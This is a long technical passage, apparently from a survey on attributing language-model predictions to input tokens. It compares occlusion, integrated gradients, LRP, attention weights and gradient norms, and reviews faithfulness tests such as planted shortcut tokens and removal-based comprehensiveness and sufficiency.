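Occlusion fails when inputs are interchangeable. Let *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂), with both inputs equal to 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, although removing both would take the output to 0. A review that contains both "awful" and "terrible" may have the same problem, because either word is enough for a negative label. Integrated gradients has to divide the full change of 1 between the inputs, but its path runs along the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, where the function has no single gradient, so the software's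 convention for ties decides the split. If *x*₂ were 1.01, it would get the whole score.

The opposite error occurs when inputs depend on one another. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24, and removing any one input reduces it to 0. Each input therefore scores 24, for a total of 72.

Redundancy of this kind also occurs inside language models. An attention layer scores each position in the text, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and sums the positions' value vectors using those weights. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) describe three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, which give an output of 1. If someone removes the first position's score, softmax gives its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Removing the first two scores together takes the output to 0. They prove that the gradient for each score is also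 close to zero in such cases, so the gradient norm can miss the same information. In a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, they found that removing the two largest attention scores together often had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

Occlusion and integrated gradients can disagree without either being wrong, as Ancona and colleagues show with an image of a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the blank space in the middle, and occlusion didn't. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in the order of each ranking, occlusion's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals those from integrated gradients had a larger effect. They infer that a single blank pixel matters little but many together matter a lot, so occlusion describes each input on its own and integrated gradients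 describes inputs acting together. They also prove that, for nonlinear models, no method in their comparison can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs.

Removing a token also produces an unnatural input. Bastings and Filippova warn that the model's output may change because this input is unlike its training data, not because the missing token mattered. The result can depend on the removal method, such as setting the token's embedding to zero or deleting the token, which shifts the position of every later token.

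### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015 for image classifiers. It begins with the target's value and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each of those amounts again, and so on down to the input. The amounts are called relevance. For a unit *j* that computes a weighted sum, a common rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

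Here $z_i w_{ij}$ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, $b_j$ is a constant, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 20 received 6, 6 and −2 from three units below it. Those inputs total 10, so the three units get relevances of 12, 12 and −4, which add up to 20.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as redistributing the prediction itself, whereas gradient methods measure local sensitivities. LRP divides the target's value among the tokens by passing it back through the layers, each of which shares it out in proportion to what each unit supplied. The tokens' scores add up only approximately to the target, because the constants in the network absorb some relevance.

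Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule gives the same scores as gradient×input for networks made of weighted sums and ReLU, the function max(0, *z*). LRP with this rule therefore also gives a score of 0 for the saturated function at *x* = 2, and it assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 in the formula.

Transformers need extra rules. An attention layer multiplies weights by value vectors, and the model computes both from the input, so the rule for a weighted sum with fixed weights doesn't apply directly. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, causes a similar difficulty. Arras and colleagues describe two versions:

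- Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights and the scale used in normalisation as constants. All the relevance in an attention layer passes through the value vectors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, call this version CP-LRP.
- AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), gives half the relevance of a product to each factor. Half of it therefore passes to the attention weights and back through softmax to the query and key vectors, from which the model computed the weights.

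A score that holds the attention weights constant can miss a token whose main effect is to direct attention. If a prompt lists several people's ages and then asks for one of them, the name in the question matters largely because it leads the model to the right entry, and the score leaves out that influence.

Arras and colleagues show that a program can compute either version as gradient×input on a slightly altered model, with one forward and one backward pass. For AttnLRP, the program replaces each product $z_a z_b$ with

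$$0.5\, z_a z_b + [\,0.5\, z_a z_b\,]_{\text{constant}}$$

The expression keeps the same value, so the model's prediction doesn't change. The backward pass ignores the part marked as constant, which halves the gradient and so gives each factor half the relevance. On two models, this method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the earlier AttnLRP software.

Splitting each product's score equally between its two factors makes the input scores depend on how someone wrote the program. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the last step splits 24 equally between that result and the 4, so the inputs 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, so their gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion scores are the same.

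You et al. also built two small attention networks for recognising handwritten digits, with the same weights multiplied in a different order. They left out the softmax step, so the order didn't change the networks' output. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, whereas identical scores would have a correlation of 1. Real transformers include softmax, so this test shows a flaw in the AttnLRP rule but not how much it affects a working language model.

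The choice of LRP rule also matters in a real model. With BERT on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with occlusion, while AttnLRP's had only 0.22. On longer film reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero with occlusion on both datasets. A low correlation with occlusion doesn't prove that a score is bad, because occlusion underrates redundant words, but scores that agree so little can't all be measuring the same thing.

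Researchers still use LRP and adapt it to new models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version meant to work with any architecture, which uses the record of operations that machine-learning software keeps for computing gradients. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to models of individual cells. It selects a combination of rules for each architecture by testing how faithful the results are, so users have to justify their choice of rules, as they do the baseline in integrated gradients.

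### Attention weights

An attention weight is an intermediate number that sets how much of one position's value vector the model copies to another position at one point in the computation. It doesn't measure how much the output reacts to a token or how much the token contributes to the output. Attention weights resemble importance scores because each attention calculation has one weight per token, the weights add up to one, and the forward pass produces them without extra computation.

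In 2019 researchers began to dispute whether attention weights could explain predictions. Most of the experiments used a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

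"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with a gradient score and with leave-one-out. The gradient score was the absolute derivative with respect to the entry that says which word is present, which equals the absolute value of gradient×input. It was computed with the attention weights held fixed. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In an LSTM model, τ between attention and the gradient score averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler model, where each position held information about its own word only, it averaged about 0.65 on both tasks. This fits the explanation that the LSTM mixes words together before attention weighs them, so a high weight on a position needn't mean a high weight on its word.

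For the second test, Jain and Wallace searched for other attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while a very different set that they found highlighted "was". The model's output was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed that review's output by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation among several, which an alternative set of weights wouldn't refute.

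They then tested whether the attention weights contained useful information by training a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours and giving it fixed weights. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.40 with equal weights and 0.75 with the LSTM's weights. It was 0.50 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions to the LSTM's using different attention weights. The pattern was similar on two sentiment tasks, but on an anaemia task the alternative weights worked as well as the LSTM's. The test shows that attention often picks out useful words, but not that the original model relied on them to the same degree.

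Later work has not settled the matter for every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with alternative attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the resulting weights did not differ from the originals. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agrees well with feature importance, and concluded from human studies that it still failed as an explanation. Those studies concerned trust and reliance, so they provide little evidence about faithfulness.

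### The case for saliency over attention

Bastings and Filippova entered this dispute in 2020 with a position paper. Their argument has six steps:

1. Papers that use attention as explanation mostly want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction.
2. The person who wants to know is usually a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one.
3. Input saliency methods exist to answer this question, and they typically cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output.
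4. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, where each position may already hold information from other words.
5. The convenience of attention is a weak reason to use it, since one line of code computes a gradient and most alternatives need at most one extra pass.
6. Researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradient scores, so they might as well use the gradient scores.

They conclude that a developer with this goal has no good reason to prefer attention. The fourth step is the strongest, and it applies more to today's models than to the LSTMs in the dispute, because a transformer has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, and information mixes further at every layer. Attention rollout tries to account for this by multiplying the weights across layers, but You et al. object that it ignores the value vectors and the layers between the attention layers.

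Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the argument is limited to its stated goal and user. They say that studying what attention does inside a model is a justified research goal, and they cite an experiment in which attention trained to match human judgements helped people finish a task faster.

Another objection is that the evidence came mostly from text classifiers, which barely need attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that a news article classifier scored 0.960 with equal attention weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Translation models do substantially worse with equal weights, so attention might be a better guide to token importance in those models. Bastings and Filippova respond by citing a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues, which found that saliency methods were better than attention even at matching words to their translations.

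A low correlation between attention and gradient×input shows that the two differ, but not which is wrong, and gradient×input fails under saturation. Jain and Wallace themselves describe such measures as insufficient for interpreting a neural model. The low correlation is therefore evidence against attention only for someone who already trusts gradients as the standard.

The most serious problem is that saliency methods may not find the words that mattered, though that is their purpose. Bastings and Filippova concede that some of these methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores for single words is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They also decline to endorse a particular method, which leaves a developer with several that disagree. By their own definitions, the gradient norm is the least suited to the role they recommend, because it measures how sensitive the output is to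 a word, not how much the word contributed to it.

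## Tests of whether the scores point at the tokens the model used

Bastings and colleagues show four heatmaps of one sentence from a film review, all for the same prediction by the same BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" has the highest score on the gradient-norm map, the lowest on the gradient×input map, and a score in the middle on the integrated gradients map. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to link certain names with certain labels couldn't tell from these maps whether it has.

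Some disagreement between maps is expected, because the scores measure different things. Deciding which map to trust requires knowing which tokens the classifier used, which is normally unknown. Researchers get around this either by training a model to rely on tokens they chose, or by removing high-scoring tokens and watching how the output changes.

### Planting a known answer

Bastings and colleagues used three sets of English texts, each with two labels. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average. IMDB contains whole film reviews, about ten times as long. The third set contains Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each set they added texts containing tokens that occurred nowhere in the original data, and they made those tokens decide the label. They call such a rule a shortcut, and they tested three types:

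| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first gives the label |

The two-token rules resemble the rating shortcut in real film reviews, where the "3" in "3 out of 10" means little without the words after it.

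To make an artificial example, they picked a text at random, inserted the special tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, whatever the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and kept the original labels. A model that relied on only one of the tokens would then often be wrong, so it had to learn the combination.

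They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained one, the BERT classifiers averaged 99.91% accuracy and the LSTMs 99.95%. Models of the same design trained without the artificial examples got 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. On ordinary texts, the shortcut models' average accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points lower than that of models that had never seen a shortcut.

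Because the shortcut tokens are known, the scores can be checked against them. Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts. *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut, so it is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other types. If the two highest scores in a text with an ordered pair go to "#1" and "dull", the precision for that text is 0.5. The rank is how far down the list of tokens, sorted from highest score to lowest, a reader has to go to find every shortcut token. If "#0" is the lower-scoring token of the pair and is in 13th place, the rank is 13.

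These are the precision scores, with a logit as the target:

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT, L2 norm | BERT, mean | BERT, gradient×input | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
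| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the L1 norm got the same scores as the L2 norm, from 0.87 to 1.0. These scores are close to perfect, whereas a random ranking would find a single planted token in a 20-token sentence about one time in 20. The mean of the same gradient scored only 0.34 to 0.46, whether the target was the logit or the probability. The norm also beat methods that take far more computation. Integrated gradients ranged from 0.47 to 0.99 with its best baseline, BERT's mask token, and got the same scores as gradient×input with a zero baseline. LIME, which hides random words in many copies of a text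 and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, ranged from 0.59 to 1.0 with 3,000 copies.

The order reversed on the LSTMs, where gradient×input did better than the norm on every dataset except IMDB with the single-token shortcut, where they tied, and IMDB with the context shortcut. The norm found the single token almost every time in the film reviews, but its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six datasets with two-token shortcuts. A method scores about 0.5 on these if it finds one token of the pair and misses the other. In the toxicity data, a reader would have to go down 26 places in the list on average to find both tokens of the context shortcut, and 13 for the ordered pair. On BERT, the rank was 2 in both cases, the best possible.

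Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, but they didn't test this. They trained each model only once, so the table doesn't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs. They recommend the L2 norm over more complex methods only for people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label.

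Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) had earlier planted single-token shortcuts in SST2, and gradient methods put the right token first only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues blame this failure on the mean, which is probably part of the reason. But when they used the mean themselves on SST2 with a single-token shortcut, it scored 0.41 to 0.43, about three times as high, so the experiments must have differed in some other way too.

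Some tests use grammar, rather than a planted shortcut, to determine which word a score should highlight. In "The sister of doctors writes", the verb has to agree with "sister", so a good score should highlight "sister" when the model chooses "writes" over "write". *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) uses sentences like this to test several methods on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. But a model could choose the right verb for another reason, such as "writes" being more common in its training data. Grammar shows only which word the model should use, whereas the accuracy checks on planted shortcuts are evidence that the model did use them.

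### Removing or keeping the top-ranked tokens

Planting tokens means training a new model, so it can't test the scores for a model that someone already has. The more common test removes tokens from the text. DeYoung and colleagues made two versions of it standard in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations. Suppose a classifier gives its label a probability of 0.90 on a full review. Without the top-scoring tokens, the probability falls to 0.40, and with only those tokens, it is 0.85. Then

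$$\text{comprehensiveness} = 0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$$

Good saliency scores give high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model needed the tokens, and low sufficiency, meaning that the tokens were nearly enough by themselves. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for several proportions of the text, such as the top 10% and 20% of tokens, and average the results.

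The raw numbers need a random baseline, because removing almost any tokens hurts a prediction. If removing 20 random tokens also lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, a comprehensiveness of 0.50 is no evidence that the scores found the tokens the model used. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a related test, removing whole steps from a model's written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

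Even with a comparison, these tests, like occlusion, give the model text unlike its training data, and they usually remove far more than one token. If 80% of a long review is removed, the model gets a string of fragments. A score could do well by picking out words that hold the grammar together.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds objections that apply to large language models in particular. The paper is about explanations that models give in words, but researchers test those with the same removals. A large model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word is removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training, and the removal test then indicates that no token mattered. The model may also refuse to answer a garbled text, or change its answer because a comma is missing, and the test then indicates that a trivial token mattered.

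Researchers have tried to limit the damage by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. Basu and Chakraborty run each test twice, once with deletion and once with what they call retrieval infill, which fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the same dataset. They leave out tokens that would themselves indicate a label. In one of their illustrations, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive, and an empty text gets 0.50. They keep only "gorgeous" and "seductive":

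| Treatment of the other tokens | Text | Probability | Share of the signal kept | Random sets beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | "gorgeous seductive" | 0.72 | 79% | 92% |
| Replace | "gorgeous a seductive an" | 0.61 | 39% | 68% |

The share of the signal kept is the rise above the empty text's 0.50, divided by the original rise. In the first row, it is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. The win rate, in the last column, compares the chosen tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The same two words get excellent results under one treatment and ordinary results under the other.

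Switching between deletion and infill also changes real results. With attention weights as the importance score, it moved 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset across the 55% win rate that Basu and Chakraborty use as the threshold for positive evidence. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, so the same scores were among the best under deletion and worse than random under infill. On long film reviews, infill usually gave higher win rates than deletion.

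A test can also replace a removed token with a special marker for a hidden word, but this suits only models trained with such markers. BERT was trained to guess hidden words, but GPT-2 was not. On 100 film-review sentences, the gradient's win rate with GPT-2 fell from 52.8% when tokens were deleted to 22.0% when they were replaced with a marker for an unknown word. Studies that include both kinds of model therefore tend to treat each kind differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

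### Controlling how much text stays

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024. It treats each token's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability that the token stays. The program draws at random for each token and sets the embeddings of the losing tokens to zero. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. With $D_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero, the measures are

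$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

High-scoring tokens are likely to be kept when measuring $D_{\text{keep}}$ and removed when measuring $D_{\text{remove}}$. If $D_0$ is 0.8, $D_{\text{keep}}$ is 0.2 and $D_{\text{remove}}$ is 0.5, soft sufficiency is 0.75 and soft comprehensiveness is about 0.63. Higher values are better for both.

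*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out a flaw in the soft sufficiency test. The test keeps more of the text when a method assigns larger scores, and keeping more text makes it easier to preserve the prediction. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores and 21 with the plain gradient. The random scores then got a higher soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.087.

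Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The rankings are identical, but if each score is the probability of keeping its token, the first method keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 1.07. To keep 40% of the tokens on average, we have to raise the first method's scores to the power 1.6 and the second's to the power 0.8. Both sets of scores then become about 0.84, 0.33 and 0.03, so the methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

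The correction makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that a sentence with some embeddings set to zero may still be unlike any real input. They also found that most methods did better than random scores only when more than about half the text was kept. They couldn't tell whether models need that much context to do the tasks or whether the methods rank the top tokens badly.

### Results for models that generate text

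BERT reads a whole text in both directions and produces a vector for each token, from which a small added layer predicts a label. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, read from left to right and predict the next token, and most current chatbots are of this type. The papers that test gradient scores on them don't all mean the same thing by "gradient":

| Source | Gradient score | Decoder-only models | Comparison with random tokens |
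|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | L1 norm, with gradient×input listed separately | LLaMA 2 7B, fine-tuned for each task | Norm better on one task of four |
| Basu and Chakraborty | "Gradient", without saying whether it is a norm or gradient×input | Seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Gradient worse in 14 of 28 combinations, with deletion |
| Huang and Chan | Plain gradient from a toolkit's default settings, with gradient×input listed separately; they don't say how they reduce the vector to one number | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B | Mixed |

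Abbasi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the norm because they define it and test it on both BERT and a decoder-only model. The tasks are sentiment (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and how similar two sentences are (STS-B). For the first three, the table gives the average fall in probability after removing the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. For STS-B, it gives the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones after the removal, so lower is better.

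| Task | BERT, random | BERT, norm | LLaMA 2, random | LLaMA 2, norm | LLaMA 2, gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.245 | 0.331 | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.236 |
| MultiNLI | 0.361 | 0.460 | 0.421 | 0.364 | 0.442 |
| QNLI | 0.273 | 0.360 | 0.284 | 0.334 | 0.353 |
| STS-B (lower is better) | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.351 | 0.255 |

On BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind, the gradient norm did better than choosing tokens at random on all four tasks. On LLaMA 2, it did better only on QNLI. The pattern was the same for sufficiency. Gradient×input did better than the norm on every LLaMA 2 task by both measures, although it had done worse than the norm on BERT with planted tokens.

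Abbasi and colleagues also ranked tokens by the length of their embeddings, which tends to be greater for rare words and is fixed for each token, whatever the model predicts. On LLaMA 2, this score had higher comprehensiveness than the gradient norm on SST-2, 0.299 against 0.216, and it also did better on MultiNLI and STS-B. If the gradient norm were finding the tokens behind the prediction, it should have done better than embedding length.

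Abbasi and colleagues replaced tokens with mask markers in BERT but deleted them in LLaMA 2, which has no such marker. The two halves of the table therefore differ in method as well as model. The fairest comparisons are within each model, where every score and the random baseline were tested the same way.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven models and four English datasets: SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI (sentence pairs for judging whether one follows from the other) and AG News (news articles sorted into four topics). They ran a sufficiency test, keeping the 20% of tokens that each score ranked highest and comparing them with 50 random sets for each of 500 texts per dataset. When the other tokens were deleted, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score, which means the score did worse than picking tokens at random. Fourteen of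 the 18 were gradient scores and four were attention.

The gradient failed most often on short texts. Its win rate fell below 50% for five of the seven models on SST-2 and for five on AG News, but for only two each on IMDB and e-SNLI. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate varied greatly by task, with 97.2% on e-SNLI, the highest of all, and 42.2% on AG News. On "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient for this model ranked "a" first, did not pick out the adjectives, and did worse than every random set.

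The count of 18 makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. Six of the 14 gradient failures have win rates between 45% and 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty report confidence intervals of about five points either way for win rates in the middle of the range, so those six could be ties with random. The other eight gradient combinations are clearly worse than random.

Some of the models could also hardly do the tasks. GPT-2 got about 31% of the answers right on e-SNLI, which has three possible labels, so it did no better than guessing. The gradient's win rate for GPT-2 on this task was 14.7% with one prompt wording and 68.6% with another. Any explanation of a guess will be unstable, so that variation should not all be attributed to the gradient.

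For three of the models, they also compared the scores with the words that people had marked as important in the e-SNLI sentences. How closely the scores matched those words had no detectable relationship with the win rate, and for the gradient the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.02. This supports the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, at least on this task.

Huang and Chan's results are more favourable to gradients. Their tests include two older ones. One removes tokens in order of score, 5% at a time, and the other adds them to an empty text in the same way. Both record how often the model's answer differs from its original one. If the scores are good, removing tokens changes the answer early, so a higher rate is better, while adding tokens restores the original answer early, so a lower rate is better.

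| Test and dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, gradient | Mistral 7B, random | Mistral 7B, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing, IMDB | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| Removing, SST2 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.283 |
| Removing, BoolQ | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.306 |
| Adding, IMDB | 0.172 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.106 |
| Adding, SST2 | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| Adding, BoolQ | 0.209 | 0.100 | 0.223 | 0.104 |

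On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the gradient easily beats random on both tests. On the two film-review datasets, it beats random when tokens are added but roughly ties with it or does worse when tokens are removed. The gradient may find enough of the sentiment words to restore the answer but miss others that are enough to preserve it when the first ones are removed.

The adding test is close to what Basu and Chakraborty measured, yet they found the gradient worse than random on SST-2 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral. Huang and Chan used Meta's instruction-tuned Llama model, while Basu and Chakraborty used the base model. One test averages over every proportion of the text, and the other keeps a fifth. The two papers may also use "gradient" for different scores. It is unclear from the published details which of these differences caused the disagreement.

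With the corrected soft tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the plain gradient averaged 0.603 for sufficiency, against 0.510 for random scores. Their average comprehensiveness was almost equal, at 0.385 for the gradient and 0.377 for random scores. On comprehensiveness, the gradient scored lower than random on all three classification datasets and higher on the two where the model writes longer text (biographies and answers to questions about a story). Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which multiplies gradients by the model's attention information, had the best average comprehensiveness at 0.420. This was only slightly better than the 0.416 for raw attention, which needs no backward pass.

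Huang and Chan also ran the soft tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. The model then can't shift its attention to other tokens when one disappears, so the change in the output comes mainly from the content of the missing tokens. In this version, the plain gradient did well on soft sufficiency and beat random scores on average for both smaller models (0.575 to 0.482 and 0.553 to 0.476). They think this is because gradients at the input measure the effect of a token's own content.

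Another way round the damaged-text problem is to average over plausible replacements for a token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this with a score that uses only the model's next-token probabilities and no gradients:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{rest of the prompt})\; P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at position } i)}$$

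The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The model doesn't directly give the probability of *v* from the words on both sides of it, so they work it out with Bayes' rule. Take an invented example where the prompt ends in "awful", the response is "negative" and only three words could fill the place:

| Word | Probability of the word | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.2 | 0.90 |
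| great | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| long | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The sum is 0.18 + 0.015 + 0.2 = 0.395, so "awful" scores log(0.90 / 0.395), or about 0.8. This measure of importance differs from the gradient's. A word that the rest of the prompt makes nearly certain scores about 0 even if the model relied on it, because the average over replacements is almost the same as the original value.

Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to eight small models, from 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with seven prompts. In one case, a Llama model gave a rambling answer to a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second half of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, meaning that the response would have been more likely with something else in its place. When they changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered clearly that the year was 1997. The score led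 to a better prompt here, but seven prompts are too few to show how often that happens. Computing the score exactly also takes a lot of computation, because a 20-token prompt has a million possible substitutions when the vocabulary is 50,000 tokens.

### Why the BERT result may not carry over

The gradient norm's near-perfect precision on BERT is the best evidence in its favour, but there are several reasons to be cautious about relying on that result for current models.

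The type of model matters. On the same data with the same rules, the gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT but missed half of each two-token shortcut on LSTMs. In Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, it beat random on all four tasks with BERT but on only one with LLaMA 2. Those two models differ in size, training and reading direction, and no one has isolated which difference is responsible. In a decoder-only model, each token can influence only the positions after it, so the opening words feed into everything that follows. That might be why the gradient sometimes picks out an initial "a", though this is a guess.

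The task is also different. Each BERT classifier was trained only to choose between two labels, while a general-purpose model chooses from its whole vocabulary. Developers also usually give it an instruction along with the text, which takes some of the importance away from the text and makes the result vary with the instruction's wording. But fine-tuning doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on every task, and the norm still did worse than random tokens on three of them.

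The effect of text length is harder to judge. The norm's lowest score on BERT, 0.87, was on long reviews with the context shortcut, and Bastings and colleagues found that most methods got worse as texts got longer. Prompts for current models can be many times longer than a film review. But Basu and Chakraborty found higher win rates on IMDB than on SST-2 for most models. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Finding two planted tokens is harder among 200 tokens than among 20. Keeping a fifth of a long review, however, leaves about 40 tokens, which will often include plenty of evidence, while keeping a fifth of a short sentence leaves about four.

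The most important difference is probably between planted and natural cues. A planted token appears nowhere else in the language and always decides the label, so all the evidence is in one or two places. In a real review, the evidence is spread over many words that overlap and sometimes conflict. Basu and Chakraborty tested the gradient on BERT with natural texts from five datasets. It significantly outperformed random tokens in 57.4% of IMDB reviews but in none of the examples from the other four datasets. Their test has little power on short sentences, so the zeros don't prove that the scores were useless, but the results are still much weaker than a precision of 0.99.

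In Abbasi and colleagues' results for BERT on natural sentiment, the gradient norm had a comprehensiveness of 0.331, compared with 0.245 for random tokens and 0.574 for DecompX, the best method available. DecompX is built for BERT-like models and tracks each token's contribution through every layer. The norm found some of what the classifier used, but most methods in the comparison did at least as well, including gradient×input, which had done very badly on BERT's planted tokens.

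Bastings and colleagues say others can apply their protocol to models of different designs and sizes. On a decoder-only model, it would avoid the damaged-text objection, because the researcher ranks the tokens of an intact text and checks the ranking against a rule the model is known to follow.

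## The objections to saliency maps

Most of the well-known objections to saliency maps come from experiments on image classifiers. Some of them don't apply to the plain gradient, though critics often direct them at the whole family of methods. A token's gradient norm also differs from the image maps in those experiments, because it reduces thousands of derivatives to one number and discards their signs.

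### Some maps hardly depend on the model

An edge detector is a program that marks where the brightness of a picture changes sharply. It uses no neural network, but its output can look very similar to a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method is useless for debugging a network if its maps would look the same whatever the network had learned. They designed two tests:

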